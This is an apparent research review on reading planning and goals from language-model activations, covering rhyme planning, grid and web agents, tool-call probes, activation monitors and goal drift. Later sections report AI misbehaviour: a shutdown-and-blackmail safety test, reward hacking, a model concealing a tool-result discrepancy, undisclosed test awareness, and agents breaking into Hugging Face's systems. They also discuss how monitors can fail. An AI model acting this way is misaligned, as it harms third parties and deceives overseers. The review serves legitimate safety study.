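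In most models, the newline also had almost no effect, even where a probe could read the rhyme there. Gemma-3-27B was the exception. When the researchers replaced one layer at a time, the last word mattered in the early layers, and the newline mattered instead from around layer 30. Five attention heads did most of the copying from the last word to the newline. This shift happens across layers before the model writes the second line, so it isn't a revision during the episode. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the effect's size varied a lot between them.

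Maar and colleagues interfered with the lookup itself by blocking attention in Gemma3 27B to the last word, to the newline, or to both. The model could still rhyme when one was blocked, but not when both were, so the two positions can partly substitute for each other.

In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads attended to the last word of the first line and the newline after it throughout the second line. The heads had a significant effect on the output only at certain tokens, usually near the end of the line. Copying just these two heads' activations from a steered run into a normal run reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four examples.

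Hanna and Ameisen found what triggers the lookup in Qwen-3 models. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching end become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line. Rhyme features then appear in the second line and stay active until the model writes the rhyme. On couplets that the models had previously rhymed, suppressing the features that detect the approaching end reduced rhyming to below 20% in all but the smallest model. Boosting them made models with more than 0.6 billion weights rhyme over two words early. A probe applied to each token of such a line might detect the rhyme, stop detecting it and then detect it again, even though the stored version never changed.

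The new rhyme could also persist through the text, if the words already written pointed to it. One of Hanna and Ameisen's controls helps distinguish this from storage in the activations. They kept the words the model had written under steering but removed the edit, and the model returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases. The steered words alone were therefore often not enough to sustain the new rhyme, and the edit at the end of the first line had to remain available to later tokens.

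Most of these models may retain only the sound that the line must match and choose the word later. When Maar and colleagues steered towards "night" or "light", which rhyme, they could change the probability of the target word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. Steering towards a sound worked much better. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to store candidate words as well.

### How common is planning?

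The studies reach very different conclusions about couplets, partly because they count different things as a plan.

| Study | Models | What the test required | Result for couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Editing a word's features changes the line | Planning |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Suppression changes the next token, a later one and the ending | Improvisation |
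| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | Steering changes the rhyme, and the line points to it | Planning in all |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Five Qwen-3 models | The new line suits the new rhyme better | Forward, but little backward |
| *Where's the Plan?* | 14 open models | Replacing the newline's activations changes the rhyme | Planning site in one |

Maar and colleagues count an effect at the last word of the first line as forward planning, and for most of their models this effect is the main evidence of planning. But that word is already in the text, so editing its activations may do little more than replace "fright" with "fear" in what the model has read. *Where's the Plan?* describes the same behaviour as conditioning on the rhyme word. An effect at the newline is more convincing, because the newline has no sound of its own and the model must have put the information there. Lindsey and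 colleagues examined the newline but not the last word, so it isn't clear how much Claude 3.5 Haiku relied on each.

Nainani and colleagues' condition on the next token also excludes a rhyme that the model doesn't use until the end of the line. Qwen-3's lookup would probably fail their test, though Hanna and Ameisen count it as forward planning.

The disagreement over backward planning is harder to resolve, because both studies tested Qwen3 models. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the steering in their test, so even a weak hint in the second line could raise the score. Hanna and Ameisen left the steering on while the model chose its last word, which may have hidden small differences between the two lines. However, a line can pass Maar and colleagues' test if it ends in a stock phrase such as "sun and rain". That requires planning only a word or two ahead, which is consistent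 with the short phrases that Hanna and Ameisen found.

Studies that use only probes are likely to find more planning than studies that also test whether changing the activations changes the output. Hanna and Ameisen repeated an earlier experiment in which a model continues a story by introducing an animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the animal with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7. But when they replaced the activations at that position with those from a prompt that led to a different animal, fewer than 10% of the stories switched to that animal.

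Model size explains some of the remaining differences, since most measures of planning improve with scale. But Llama-3.1-70B didn't use the newline, while the much smaller Gemma-3-27B did. Planning also depends on the task. Gemma-2-2B planned in some programs but not in the carrot couplet, and the path-finding models looked further ahead than those trained on grammar.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only where it reduces their training error enough to be worthwhile. Ordinary training on existing text does less to encourage planning, because the text supplies the correct "an" even if the model would have written "a". Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may encourage it more, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

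## Decoding a language model agent's plan before and after it reasons

When a language model agent writes out its reasoning before it names an action, researchers can compare its activations from before and after that reasoning.

Early work on language models' plans did not include reasoning. *Unlocking the Future* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024) trained two seven-billion-parameter models to fill in six-step plans for Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking coloured blocks, and examined 400 puzzles that the models had solved. At the first step, a probe could predict the block needed at the sixth step 51% of the time, and its accuracy rose as the model approached that step. But each test puzzle had only one shortest solution, so the prompt determined the sixth step, and the probe itself may have computed part of the solution. The researchers also blocked the model's attention to the earlier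 steps. Making only the second step visible again raised the probability of the correct sixth step by 0.24 in one of the models. That model therefore used earlier steps, though perhaps only to work out the blocks' current positions.

### The map before and after reasoning

Arghal and colleagues ran their grid experiments on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before it acts. In the main experiments, the model crossed fully visible grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The researchers recorded activations from the last few tokens before the reasoning began and the last few before the model named its action. Both sets of activations come from a single step, with the same view of the grid, so comparing them can't show what happens to a goal or plan over an episode.

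Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to label a single grid square as agent, goal, wall or open, given the model's activations and the square's coordinates. They then applied the probe to every square to produce a map. A nonlinear probe, they report, labelled 69% to 75% of squares correctly, depending on grid size, while a linear probe labelled only 20% to 39% correctly. They conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly.

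That doesn't follow, because of how the linear probe works. Its score for "goal" at the square $(x, y)$ has the form

$$w \cdot h + ax + by + c$$

where $h$ is the activations. The term $w \cdot h$ is the same for every square, so the probe has no way to use the activations to pick out a particular one. It would do badly however the model stored the map. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, gave each square its own linear readout and labelled 96% of squares correctly from the same model. Their task was easier, with 5-by-5 grids and a prompt that listed the squares seen so far, but it shows that a linear probe can read a map from this model.

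The nonlinear probe's score also needs a baseline, because a probe could learn from the coordinates alone that the outer ring of each grid is wall. That ring makes up 24 of the 49 squares in the smallest grids. Locating the agent and the goal is a better test because their positions vary between grids. The table gives results for 11-by-11 grids, in percent.

| Type of square | Squares found, before | Squares found, after | Labels correct, before | Labels correct, after |
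|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 68 | 68 | 87 | 75 |
| Open | 81 | 51 | 74 | 72 |
| Agent | 85 | 55 | 21 | 5 |
| Goal | 83 | 56 | 15 | 4 |
| All squares | 75 | 60 | 75 | 60 |

Before the model reasoned, the probe usually found the agent, but only about a fifth of the squares it labelled "agent" were correct, so it labelled roughly four squares per map, mostly close together. After the model reasoned, the probe labelled about eleven. The decoded position of the goal became less precise in the same way.

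Another nonlinear probe estimated the number of steps to the goal with an average error of 3.2 steps before reasoning and 2.7 after. After reasoning, the activations seem to contain less information about the goal's location, but about as much about its distance.

### Mistakes that fit the decoded map

If the model has a blurred map, some of its wrong moves may be sensible on that map. Arghal and colleagues tested this with a *recovery* measure, the share of wrong moves that would have been right if the map decoded before reasoning were the real grid.

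Suppose the goal is four squares to the agent's right in an open grid, so only "right" is on a shortest path, but the decoded map puts the goal one row too high. On that map, "up" is also a good move. If the agent moves up, the mistake counts as recovered, but a move down does not. If six out of ten mistakes are recovered, recovery is 60%.

The actual average was 57.9%, with 88.4% in grids with few walls and 37.4% in the most maze-like ones. The researchers infer that a substantial share of the agent's failures come from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

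I expect some recovery by luck, though. In the example, an agent choosing at random among the three wrong moves would go up a third of the time.

 

The opposite comparison also fits this explanation poorly. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 86.6% were right on the real grid in the smallest grids and 61.1% in the largest. At every grid size, the agent's moves fit the real grid at least as well as they fit the decoded map. The model evidently had better information than the probe recovered, which is unsurprising given that the whole grid was in its prompt and it had not yet reasoned about it.

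### Drawn to a useless key

In the grids with a key but no door to open, most of the agent's wrong moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues also built grids with two equally short paths to the goal and put a useless key on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it. With about a hundred runs of each kind, that difference could be due to chance.

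The researchers don't report how often the agent took the same path when there was no key on it, so we can't compare the 67.3% directly with an even split. With the missing-door result, though, it is reasonable evidence that irrelevant objects attract the agent when they resemble goals. The agent doesn't need memory for this to happen, because the key is in the prompt at every step until the agent collects it, and any of those prompts can lead the agent off course.

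### Decoding ten moves at once

The researchers next tried to decode the agent's plan. They took activations from the first decision of each episode and trained a small transformer to predict the agent's next ten moves.

The decoder predicted all ten moves at once. If it had predicted them one by one, it could have used its earlier predictions to make the later ones. After predicting "right, right", for example, it might predict "right" again because paths often continue in a straight line. The result would look like a coherent plan even if the model's activations encoded only the first move. Predicting the moves together prevents this, but the decoder could still read the rough positions of the agent and goal from the activations and compute a path between them.

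A prediction counted as correct at length $N$ only if all of the first $N$ moves were right. Random guessing would succeed with probability $0.25^N$. For the next move alone, accuracy rose from 41.5% before reasoning to 66.5% after it. For plans of five or more moves, predictions from the activations before reasoning were more accurate than those from after it, though accuracy at five moves was only 7.3%.

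The decoder's 7.3% accuracy at five moves is about 75 times the chance rate of 0.1%, but random guessing is a very weak baseline because real paths are far from random. A decoder that got the first move right 41.5% of the time and repeated it would also score 7.3% if the agent kept going in the same direction about 65% of the time. A fairer baseline would account for how paths usually run.

The advantage for longer plans is also uncertain. The researchers tested the decoder on 300 episodes, so 7.3% is roughly 22 of them. An earlier version of the paper gave different figures. In that version, next-move accuracy rose from 40.3% to 53.9%, and the activations from before the reasoning were already ahead at four moves, by 13% to 9%.

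The rise in next-move accuracy is expected, since the model chooses its move while it reasons. The 66.5% figure is more surprising, because the model has all but settled on a move by the end of its reasoning, yet the decoder still gets a third of them wrong. Since the decoder misses so many decisions that the model has already made, its poor scores on later moves can't show that the model has no plan for them. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) nevertheless concludes from other tasks that activations during written reasoning mainly support the next few transitions, not a long-range plan.

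The agent sees only the current grid at each step, so the decoded moves aren't a plan that it carries from one step to the next. A decoder that predicts the fifth move from the first decision is predicting what the model will decide when it starts again from a new grid. It can succeed because the model tends to reach consistent decisions.

### Overwritten or written down?

Arghal and colleagues describe the change as a partial decay of planning information. But the reasoning does not overwrite the map or the plan, because later tokens leave earlier activations unchanged. The model can still attend to the map decoded before the reasoning. The fall from 75% to 60% is a difference between two positions in the text, not a change over time at one position. As with the stored rhymes, a weak probe score at the newest token may mean only that the information is elsewhere.

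*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on where it might be. The team overlaps with the earlier one and used the same model, on a single 9-by-9 grid with a key and a door. Probes again did worse after reasoning: they identified the agent's exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after, and their accuracy on whether the agent had the key fell from 100% to 89.5%. The perfect score before reasoning isn't surprising, because the prompt states whether the agent has the key.

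The researchers also stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and asked it about nearby walls, the key and the door. It answered 82.8% of the questions correctly before its choice of move had settled and 83.0% afterwards. The model could still retrieve these facts late in its reasoning, though it may have done so by rereading the prompt.

In a more direct test, the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another that had led to a different move, then made the model choose a move immediately. The model gave the move that matched the reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move that matched the prompt only 0.13 to 0.17. This held even when they used only the first tenth of the reasoning. Since most of the early reasoning describes the grid, the model may have been relying more on its own description of the grid than on the grid in the prompt.

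Edits to the activations did much less:

- Steering near the end of the reasoning produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same as a random vector.
- Replacing the activations of up to twelve tokens at one layer with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases at best.

The comparison is uneven, because transplanted text changes every layer at every token it covers. Earlier patching experiments by Arghal and colleagues suggest the same difficulty. They moved the agent or the goal in small grids so that the correct action changed, then copied activations between the two versions. They tried patching the tokens for the whole grid, those for the altered squares, and those just before and just after the reasoning. Patching any one of three layers alone never changed the agent's action in 456 runs. Patching all layers together did, although the paper's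 main text and appendix are inconsistent about which tokens this worked for.

A single-layer patch leaves the original information in the other layers, where later tokens can still attend to it. The model could therefore still be using its map despite the null result, though the experiment doesn't show that it uses the version the probe decoded.

Okcu and colleagues' early stopping also shows that, within a decision, the model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. The probability of the move it finally made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The model rarely corrected what it reported about the grid when its preferred move changed. Across 682 such changes, the correctness of any of its answers changed only 14 times.

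Reasoning can also make representations more useful. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo et al., 2026) studied another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, on a version of Blocksworld that replaces the names of actions with unrelated words, such as "attack" for "pick up". Over the first 7,000 or so tokens of reasoning, the model's activations for each renamed action became more similar to those for the same action under other names. Injecting these later activations near the start of the reasoning raised accuracy from 33% to as much as 43%.

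These researchers read the activations at the words for the actions throughout the reasoning, not just at its end. They also gave QwQ's reasoning to the base model from which QwQ had been trained, and the base model's activations changed in much the same way. A model can apparently rebuild much of this understanding by reading the text, so the text itself may preserve much of it.

### Knowing the better move without making it

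Even a model that has the right information may not act on it. In three cases, Okcu and colleagues found that the agent walked into a wall it had correctly reported. Luo and colleagues looked for the same problem on a larger scale, testing whether a model's activations show which option is better when the model picks a worse one. They studied GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

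Their first task was a 5-by-5 grid in which the agent could see only the four neighbouring squares. The prompt listed everything it had seen so far, so it didn't have to remember the map. The researchers defined the value of an action $a$ in situation $s$ as

$$V(s,a) = -d(s_a, g)$$

where $d(s_a, g)$ is the length of the shortest known path to the goal $g$ from the square the action leads to, treating unseen squares as open. In one example, the agent is three squares below the goal with an obstacle directly above it. Moving left or right leaves four steps to go, so each has a value of −4. Moving down leaves six, for a value of −6. A linear probe read the values of all four moves from the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning.

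The second task was WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the reward depends on how well the purchase matches a request. WebShop has no shortest path to measure, so the researchers estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue 40 times from that click and averaging the rewards. The probe compared the activations at two product names in the prompt and predicted which product had the higher value.

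The table shows how often the probe and the model's own choice disagreed, as a percentage of the decisions tested.

| Task | Probe right, model wrong | Model right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 34.2–58.3 | 0.1–1.8 |
| WebShop | 39.8–43.9 | 8.3–12.7 |

Luo and colleagues call this *value-policy dissociation*. In the grid, the models often moved back and forth between the same squares, and the smaller Qwen model did so in 81.2% of episodes. Even then, a probe could usually read the better move, so the repeated moves did not necessarily mean that the agent had forgotten its goal.

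However, the researchers trained the probe on the correct values, so it may have combined facts about the map into an evaluation that the model itself never made. The probe handled detours around obstacles, which an estimate based on straight-line distance gets wrong, but this doesn't show whether the model or the probe did the evaluating.

Steering offers a better test of whether the models could use this information. Pushing the activations in the direction that the probe read had weak and inconsistent effects. The researchers then tried a method they call *Natural Value Transport*, which learns how activations change when the values do. In the grid, they compared prompts that were identical except that one square was marked as free or blocked. From many such pairs, they fitted a matrix $B$ that turns a change in values $\delta v$ into a change in activations, and steered with

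$$h' = h + \alpha B\,\delta v$$

This shifted the models' preferences more reliably, especially in later layers. When the researchers used the probe to choose the better action and used this method to push the model towards it throughout an episode, results improved in every case.

| Model | Grid success (%) | WebShop reward (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 → 30 | 0.473 → 0.501 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58 → 64 | 0.417 → 0.458 |
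| Qwen2.5-32B | 59 → 68 | 0.358 → 0.452 |

The grid results come from 100 maps, so the gain for GPT-OSS-20B is six more successes. Some of the improvement must also come from the probe's training, because the probe supplied the target each time the researchers steered the model. In the grid, they also replaced any move into a known obstacle or off the board with the valid move that the probe scored highest. If the unsteered runs lacked this correction, it could account for part of the gain. As with the maze mouse, the researchers steered again at each decision, so the improvement doesn't show that a corrected evaluation would last into the next step.

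## Reading activations while language model agents work on long tasks

The grid agent of Arghal and colleagues began every step without a record of earlier ones, but most practical agents keep one as text. They act through *tool calls*, written commands that make other software search a database, run code or click on a web page. The software adds its output to the record, and the model reads the whole record again before its next call. The record normally includes the user's request, so over dozens of calls the model could carry a goal forward in its activations or work it out again from the request each time.

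### Which call feeds which

A customer-service agent might call one tool to find a customer's ID, then use that ID in a second call to fetch the customer's orders, so the second call depends on the first. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, tested whether a model's activations encode such dependencies. They ran Qwen3-32B, an open model, as an agent in a simulated shop and collected 1,129 pairs of calls from 105 episodes. In 286 pairs, the later call reused text from the earlier call's result.

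Their linear probe read the activations, averaged over seven layers, at the token that ends each of the two calls. The table compares it with decoders that received other information. The score is the probability that a decoder ranks a linked pair above an unlinked one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| What the decoder received | Score |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.869 |
| Activations, with shuffled labels (average) | 0.491 |
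| Order and number of calls | 0.792 |
| Order and tool names | 0.823 |
| Order, tool names and overlapping text | 0.830 |
| Order and an untrained model's activations | 0.738 |

The order of the calls is enough to predict most of the answer, presumably because requests to a shop tend to follow the same few routines. Adding the activations improves the prediction by 0.04 to 0.08, depending on the baseline. They also improved it on three other sets of tasks in which the agent had to chain calls and react to results. When the model wrote all its calls at once, the activations added nothing beyond the order of the calls.

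This is weak evidence of a plan. The model has already written the second call when the probe reads it, so the probe may be reading a record of what the agent has done. A plan would have to be readable at the first call, before the second exists. Limiting the probe to one of the two calls, or to one layer, lowered its score by 0.03 to 0.08, to at best slightly above the score for order alone.

Sun and Kazakov also changed what the tools returned. Swapping an ID for another valid one hardly affected the decoded links, although only 32 of the 120 swaps touched a value that a later call needed. Replacing a result with an empty one changed the links in 53% of episodes. That could be because agents often make different calls after an empty result, so on a second set of tasks the researchers replayed the same calls whatever the tools returned. Empty results still affected the links more than swapped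 IDs did. The activations seem to encode that one call supplies a value to another, more than the value itself.

Finally, they patched the activations at an earlier call with those from a different episode. At a later call, which they had not patched, the probe's output shifted towards the links in that other episode. So information about the links passes from one step to later ones. But the agent still made the same tool call, so they found no sign that it used the information.

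### More layers in later turns

Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, measured how much of the network an agent uses as a task goes on. They skipped one layer $s$ at a time and measured how far this changed what each later layer $l$ added to the residual stream:

$$E(s,l) = \max_p \frac{\lVert C_l - \tilde{C}_l \rVert}{\lVert C_l \rVert}$$

Here $C_l$ is the layer's normal contribution, $\tilde{C}_l$ is its contribution after the skip, and the maximum is over token positions $p$.

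In a coding task, skipping a layer on the first turn mostly had small, local effects. By the fourth turn, the effects spread through most of the network, and the middle and deep layers had become much more important for the text that followed. The same shift appeared in two further sets of episodes covering research, coding and data tables, and in a second model.

Cui and Luo also compared the direction of each layer's contribution with the residual stream it was added to. On the first turn, the layers mostly reinforced the stream. By the fifth turn, many layers alternated between reinforcing and opposing it. They call the opposing contributions "correction" and treat frequent correction as a sign of deep, iterative planning.

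That reading goes too far, because the corrections happen between layers during a single pass through the network, not from one step of the task to the next. $E$ also takes the largest effect over all positions, so it tends to rise as the text grows with each turn. A useful control would be an equally long conversation that needs no planning. Even with that control, these measurements would show how much work each layer does, but not what that work is about.

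### Detecting that an agent has gone off course

A monitor doesn't have to decode a whole plan to be useful. It could look for signs that the agent has stopped doing what the user asked. An early method of this kind is TaskTracker, which Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced in 2024 for models that read outside text, such as a document that might contain instructions of its own. It compares the model's activations before and after the model reads the new text:

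$$\Delta = h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}}$$

A small classifier then uses $\Delta$ to predict whether the model has left its task. Subtraction removes much of what is specific to the user's request, so the same classifier can work for many requests.

But $\Delta$ contains everything the new text contributed, including its topic, its style and the fact that it contains a command. A model may read a command and ignore it, so to show that $\Delta$ reflects a change of goal, researchers would have to compare cases where the same text did and did not divert the model. The method also tests for an abrupt departure at a known moment, whereas goal drift, as researchers measure it from behaviour, can be gradual.

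Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) give an example of a probe that depends on incidental features in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* They studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it used live websites. The model was supposed to choose each action from a list of those available on the page, but in 32.6% of 2,071 cases, it invented an action that wasn't on the list. For instance, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't listed.

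A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted these invented actions before the model had written anything, scoring 0.80 on the same scale as above. Steering with a similar probe, trained at the point where the model starts to name the page element, corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. Aghzal and colleagues infer that the model is committed to the invented action before it begins to write.

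The researchers then changed the format of the action list from JSON to a numbered list. The probe became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect, although the websites and tasks were the same. The direction they had found evidently depended on the layout of the prompt. The early prediction may also not be evidence of commitment, since a probe could learn to recognise the kinds of page on which this model tends to make mistakes.

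This matters more for agents than for models that answer one question, because an agent's input changes at every step. A 2026 study by Lampinen and colleagues, cited by Aghzal and colleagues, found that the directions that encode a fact can change dramatically over a conversation. A goal probe trained on early turns might therefore fail on later ones even if the agent's goal stayed the same, as with the changing code in the corridor example.

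### Turning activations into text

A probe can find only what its designers thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that doesn't need a list of candidates. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the *verbalizer*, receives a single activation vector $h$ and writes a description of it. The other, the *reconstructor*, receives only the description and tries to produce the original vector. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible, and measure success by the share of variance explained:

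$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the description is no help, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

That measure does not require the description to be true or even readable. The researchers first train both copies on summaries of ordinary text and penalise the verbalizer for straying too far, which keeps its output in normal language.

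The best-known example comes from a safety test of whether a model will resort to blackmail. Claude Opus 4.6, working as an agent, learns that an engineer named Kyle will shut it down and that Kyle is having an affair. In one run, the model did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. However, the descriptions of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

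Nobody can directly check whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the conditions that ought to affect that belief. When they made the scenarios more realistic, for example, signs of the belief became less common. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports such signs in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, though the model never mentioned being tested. It also reports them in 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations.

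These rates show little about how the belief develops, because the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the sign appeared at any of them. A suspicion that arose on the first turn and lasted throughout would count the same as one that appeared for a single token.

Another of their cases does follow a belief through the text. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned that language well before the model wrote any of it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers traced the fault to training examples in which someone had translated the question but not the answer into English. The belief in this case was about the user, but the same procedure could track a goal.

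The descriptions can also be wrong, and they sometimes quote phrases that don't appear in the text. Their general themes are more reliable than their details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several nearby tokens. As with other powerful probes, the verbalizer may add inferences that the original model never made, because it is itself a large language model. Given activations that encode a story about an engineer, an affair and a shutdown, it might describe the story as contrived even if the activations didn't encode that judgment.

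Researchers can partly test a description of a model's activations by editing it. In one experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token's activations, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the activations at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect. At least in this case, the description captured something the model was using.

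### Before, during or after the act

*Reward hacking* means getting a good score on a task without doing what its designers wanted, for example by copying an answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three leading open models and three benchmarks for agents. The behaviour it describes ranges from copying remembered solutions to reasoning about hidden tests.

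Goodfire, an interpretability company, found a direction by comparing average activations on simple, made-up code examples. Probes based on this direction caught reward hacking that a second language model missed when it read the agents' written reasoning. The probes also worked on data quite unlike their training examples.

To interpret the signal, the researchers looked for internet texts that activate it strongly. One describes computers designed to do well on speed tests without being fast in ordinary use. Another describes a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, but cheated by hiding information in the maps. These examples support the claim that the signal is related to cheating. But both texts describe cheating by others, so the signal might also appear when an honest agent reads a file about cheating.

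Goodfire says that the signal accompanies reward hacking, and proposes using it to pause runs and stop hacks in progress. This would work only if the signal appears before the hack is complete. The timing also affects how to interpret the signal. A signal that appears several steps before the first dishonest action could reflect an intention to cheat that the agent carries forward. If it appears only as the agent cheats, the agent may have recognized what it was doing without having planned it.

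Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a code-running tool rigged to return 492. The model called the tool, ignored the result and reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions of the model's activations referred to deception only at the token where it gave the answer. The researchers conclude that the model noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

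The same case is also good evidence of persistence, though of an answer rather than a goal. Features for a number ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question. A separate analysis of how features influenced the output indicated that the model later drew on both this early answer and the tool's result, and gave more weight to its own answer. So the model worked out an answer before the tool call, didn't write it down, and used it after the call.

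### Following one goal through an episode

No published study appears to have followed a single goal through a deployed agent's activations from the start of an episode to its end. The studies described above instead examine links between calls, the involvement of layers, or a belief or warning sign at selected tokens.

Activation patching is hard to use on long tasks partly because it needs two runs that differ in only one respect. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create such pairs by removing their web agent's chosen action from the list of options. The agent invented an action in only 38% of cases, and after one step the two runs had diverged too far to compare. The researchers also could not trace the invented actions to a few parts of the network. Their best adjustment to selected components corrected 8.9% of these actions.

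Their agent also had more than one source for the same information. When the researchers corrupted the action list, the agent often failed to name a valid element unless it had used that element at an earlier step and could take the name from its history. This was the case in half of the valid steps. Tampering only with the current page would not reveal this memory, and erasing only the history might not either, because the agent could use the page instead. Aghzal and colleagues call for methods that track how a plan emerges across layers and steps and identify when the agent stops exploring and settles on it.

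Natural language autoencoders also require a lot of compute. They write hundreds of tokens for every activation they describe, and Anthropic considers it impractical to run one on every token of a long transcript. Researchers could instead sample ten neighbouring tokens at the end of each turn, which would allow the check for recurring claims and produce 500 descriptions in a fifty-turn episode. They could look for the user's goal in each description, then change the request halfway through some episodes and see how long the old goal remained.

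Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders for a narrower purpose, to audit two of its models before release. Its interpretability team has shifted much of its effort from seeking a complete account of how networks work to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is a concern that models will do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Google DeepMind's team made a similar turn towards practical problems a year earlier (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

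After an incident, investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, as Lindsey puts it, but they can't always find out. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, worked from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's report or OpenAI's own. Rerunning the model on the transcripts could in principle have recovered its activations, but METR couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either.

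## Measuring goal drift from behaviour

A language model agent is instructed to run an investment fund with low carbon emissions. Twenty quarters later, it buys shares in an oil company. Its instructions are still at the top of the text it reads before every trade. The trades show that it has departed from them, but not why. The model may no longer use the instruction at all, which would amount to losing the goal. It may still use it but give more weight to something else, such as a pension fund's repeated requests for better returns. Or it may be continuing a pattern in its own record, where the last few trades were also in oil.

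The explanations call for different remedies. Repeating the instruction could restore a lost goal, while an agent that imitates its record might need a cleaner record. To tell from behaviour which explanation applies, researchers have to vary the instruction, the competing pressure and the record one at a time.

### A fund with two goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) simulated such a fund in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. Each step is one trading quarter, in which the agent reads prices and news and trades through tools. Its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the text, gives it one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions. Each stock serves only one of these goals. For 30 steps, the agent receives emails and articles with arguments for the other goal, but no orders to adopt it.

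The drift score compares the share of its available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal under pressure, $\phi_e$, with the same share in a run without pressure, $\phi_b$:

$$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

If the agent invests 80% in line with its goal without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. Differences in the other direction count as zero, so chance variation raises the average. Two pairs of runs with differences of +0.1 and −0.1 have an average score of 0.05, even though the agent has not drifted overall.

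Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. These models have long been superseded, so their ranking is only of historical interest. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit. In the profit version, the two stronger models drifted most, which one would not expect if they were forgetting the goal. Telling the agent that profit was its only goal and that it should ignore emissions greatly reduced the drift. The longer prompt may have made the goal harder to neglect, but it also removed an ambiguity, since a manager told to maximise profit might reasonably listen to worried stakeholders.

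In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a set size, then switch to its ultimate goal of cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the wrong shares no more than in its baseline, even after 64 steps. The researchers scored buying and selling separately, and most drift came from failing to sell old shares. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, mostly bought the right new shares but kept many of the old ones. An agent that buys the right shares evidently still has access to its goal, so its failure to sell old ones is poor evidence that it has lost that goal.

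The researchers also asked each agent to state its goal at the end. When they combined the switch with pressure, GPT-4o mini stated a goal that differed from its instructions in a large majority of runs. This matches its trades, but the model could have inferred the goal from its record of those trades.

### Distance or imitation

Arike and colleagues then tested whether the agent drifts because its instructions are too far back in the text. If so, any filler of the same length should cause as much drift. They replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single message that repeated one token, and most drift scores fell sharply. Distance alone therefore explains little of the drift, although a repeated token is probably easier to ignore than thousands of words about trading.

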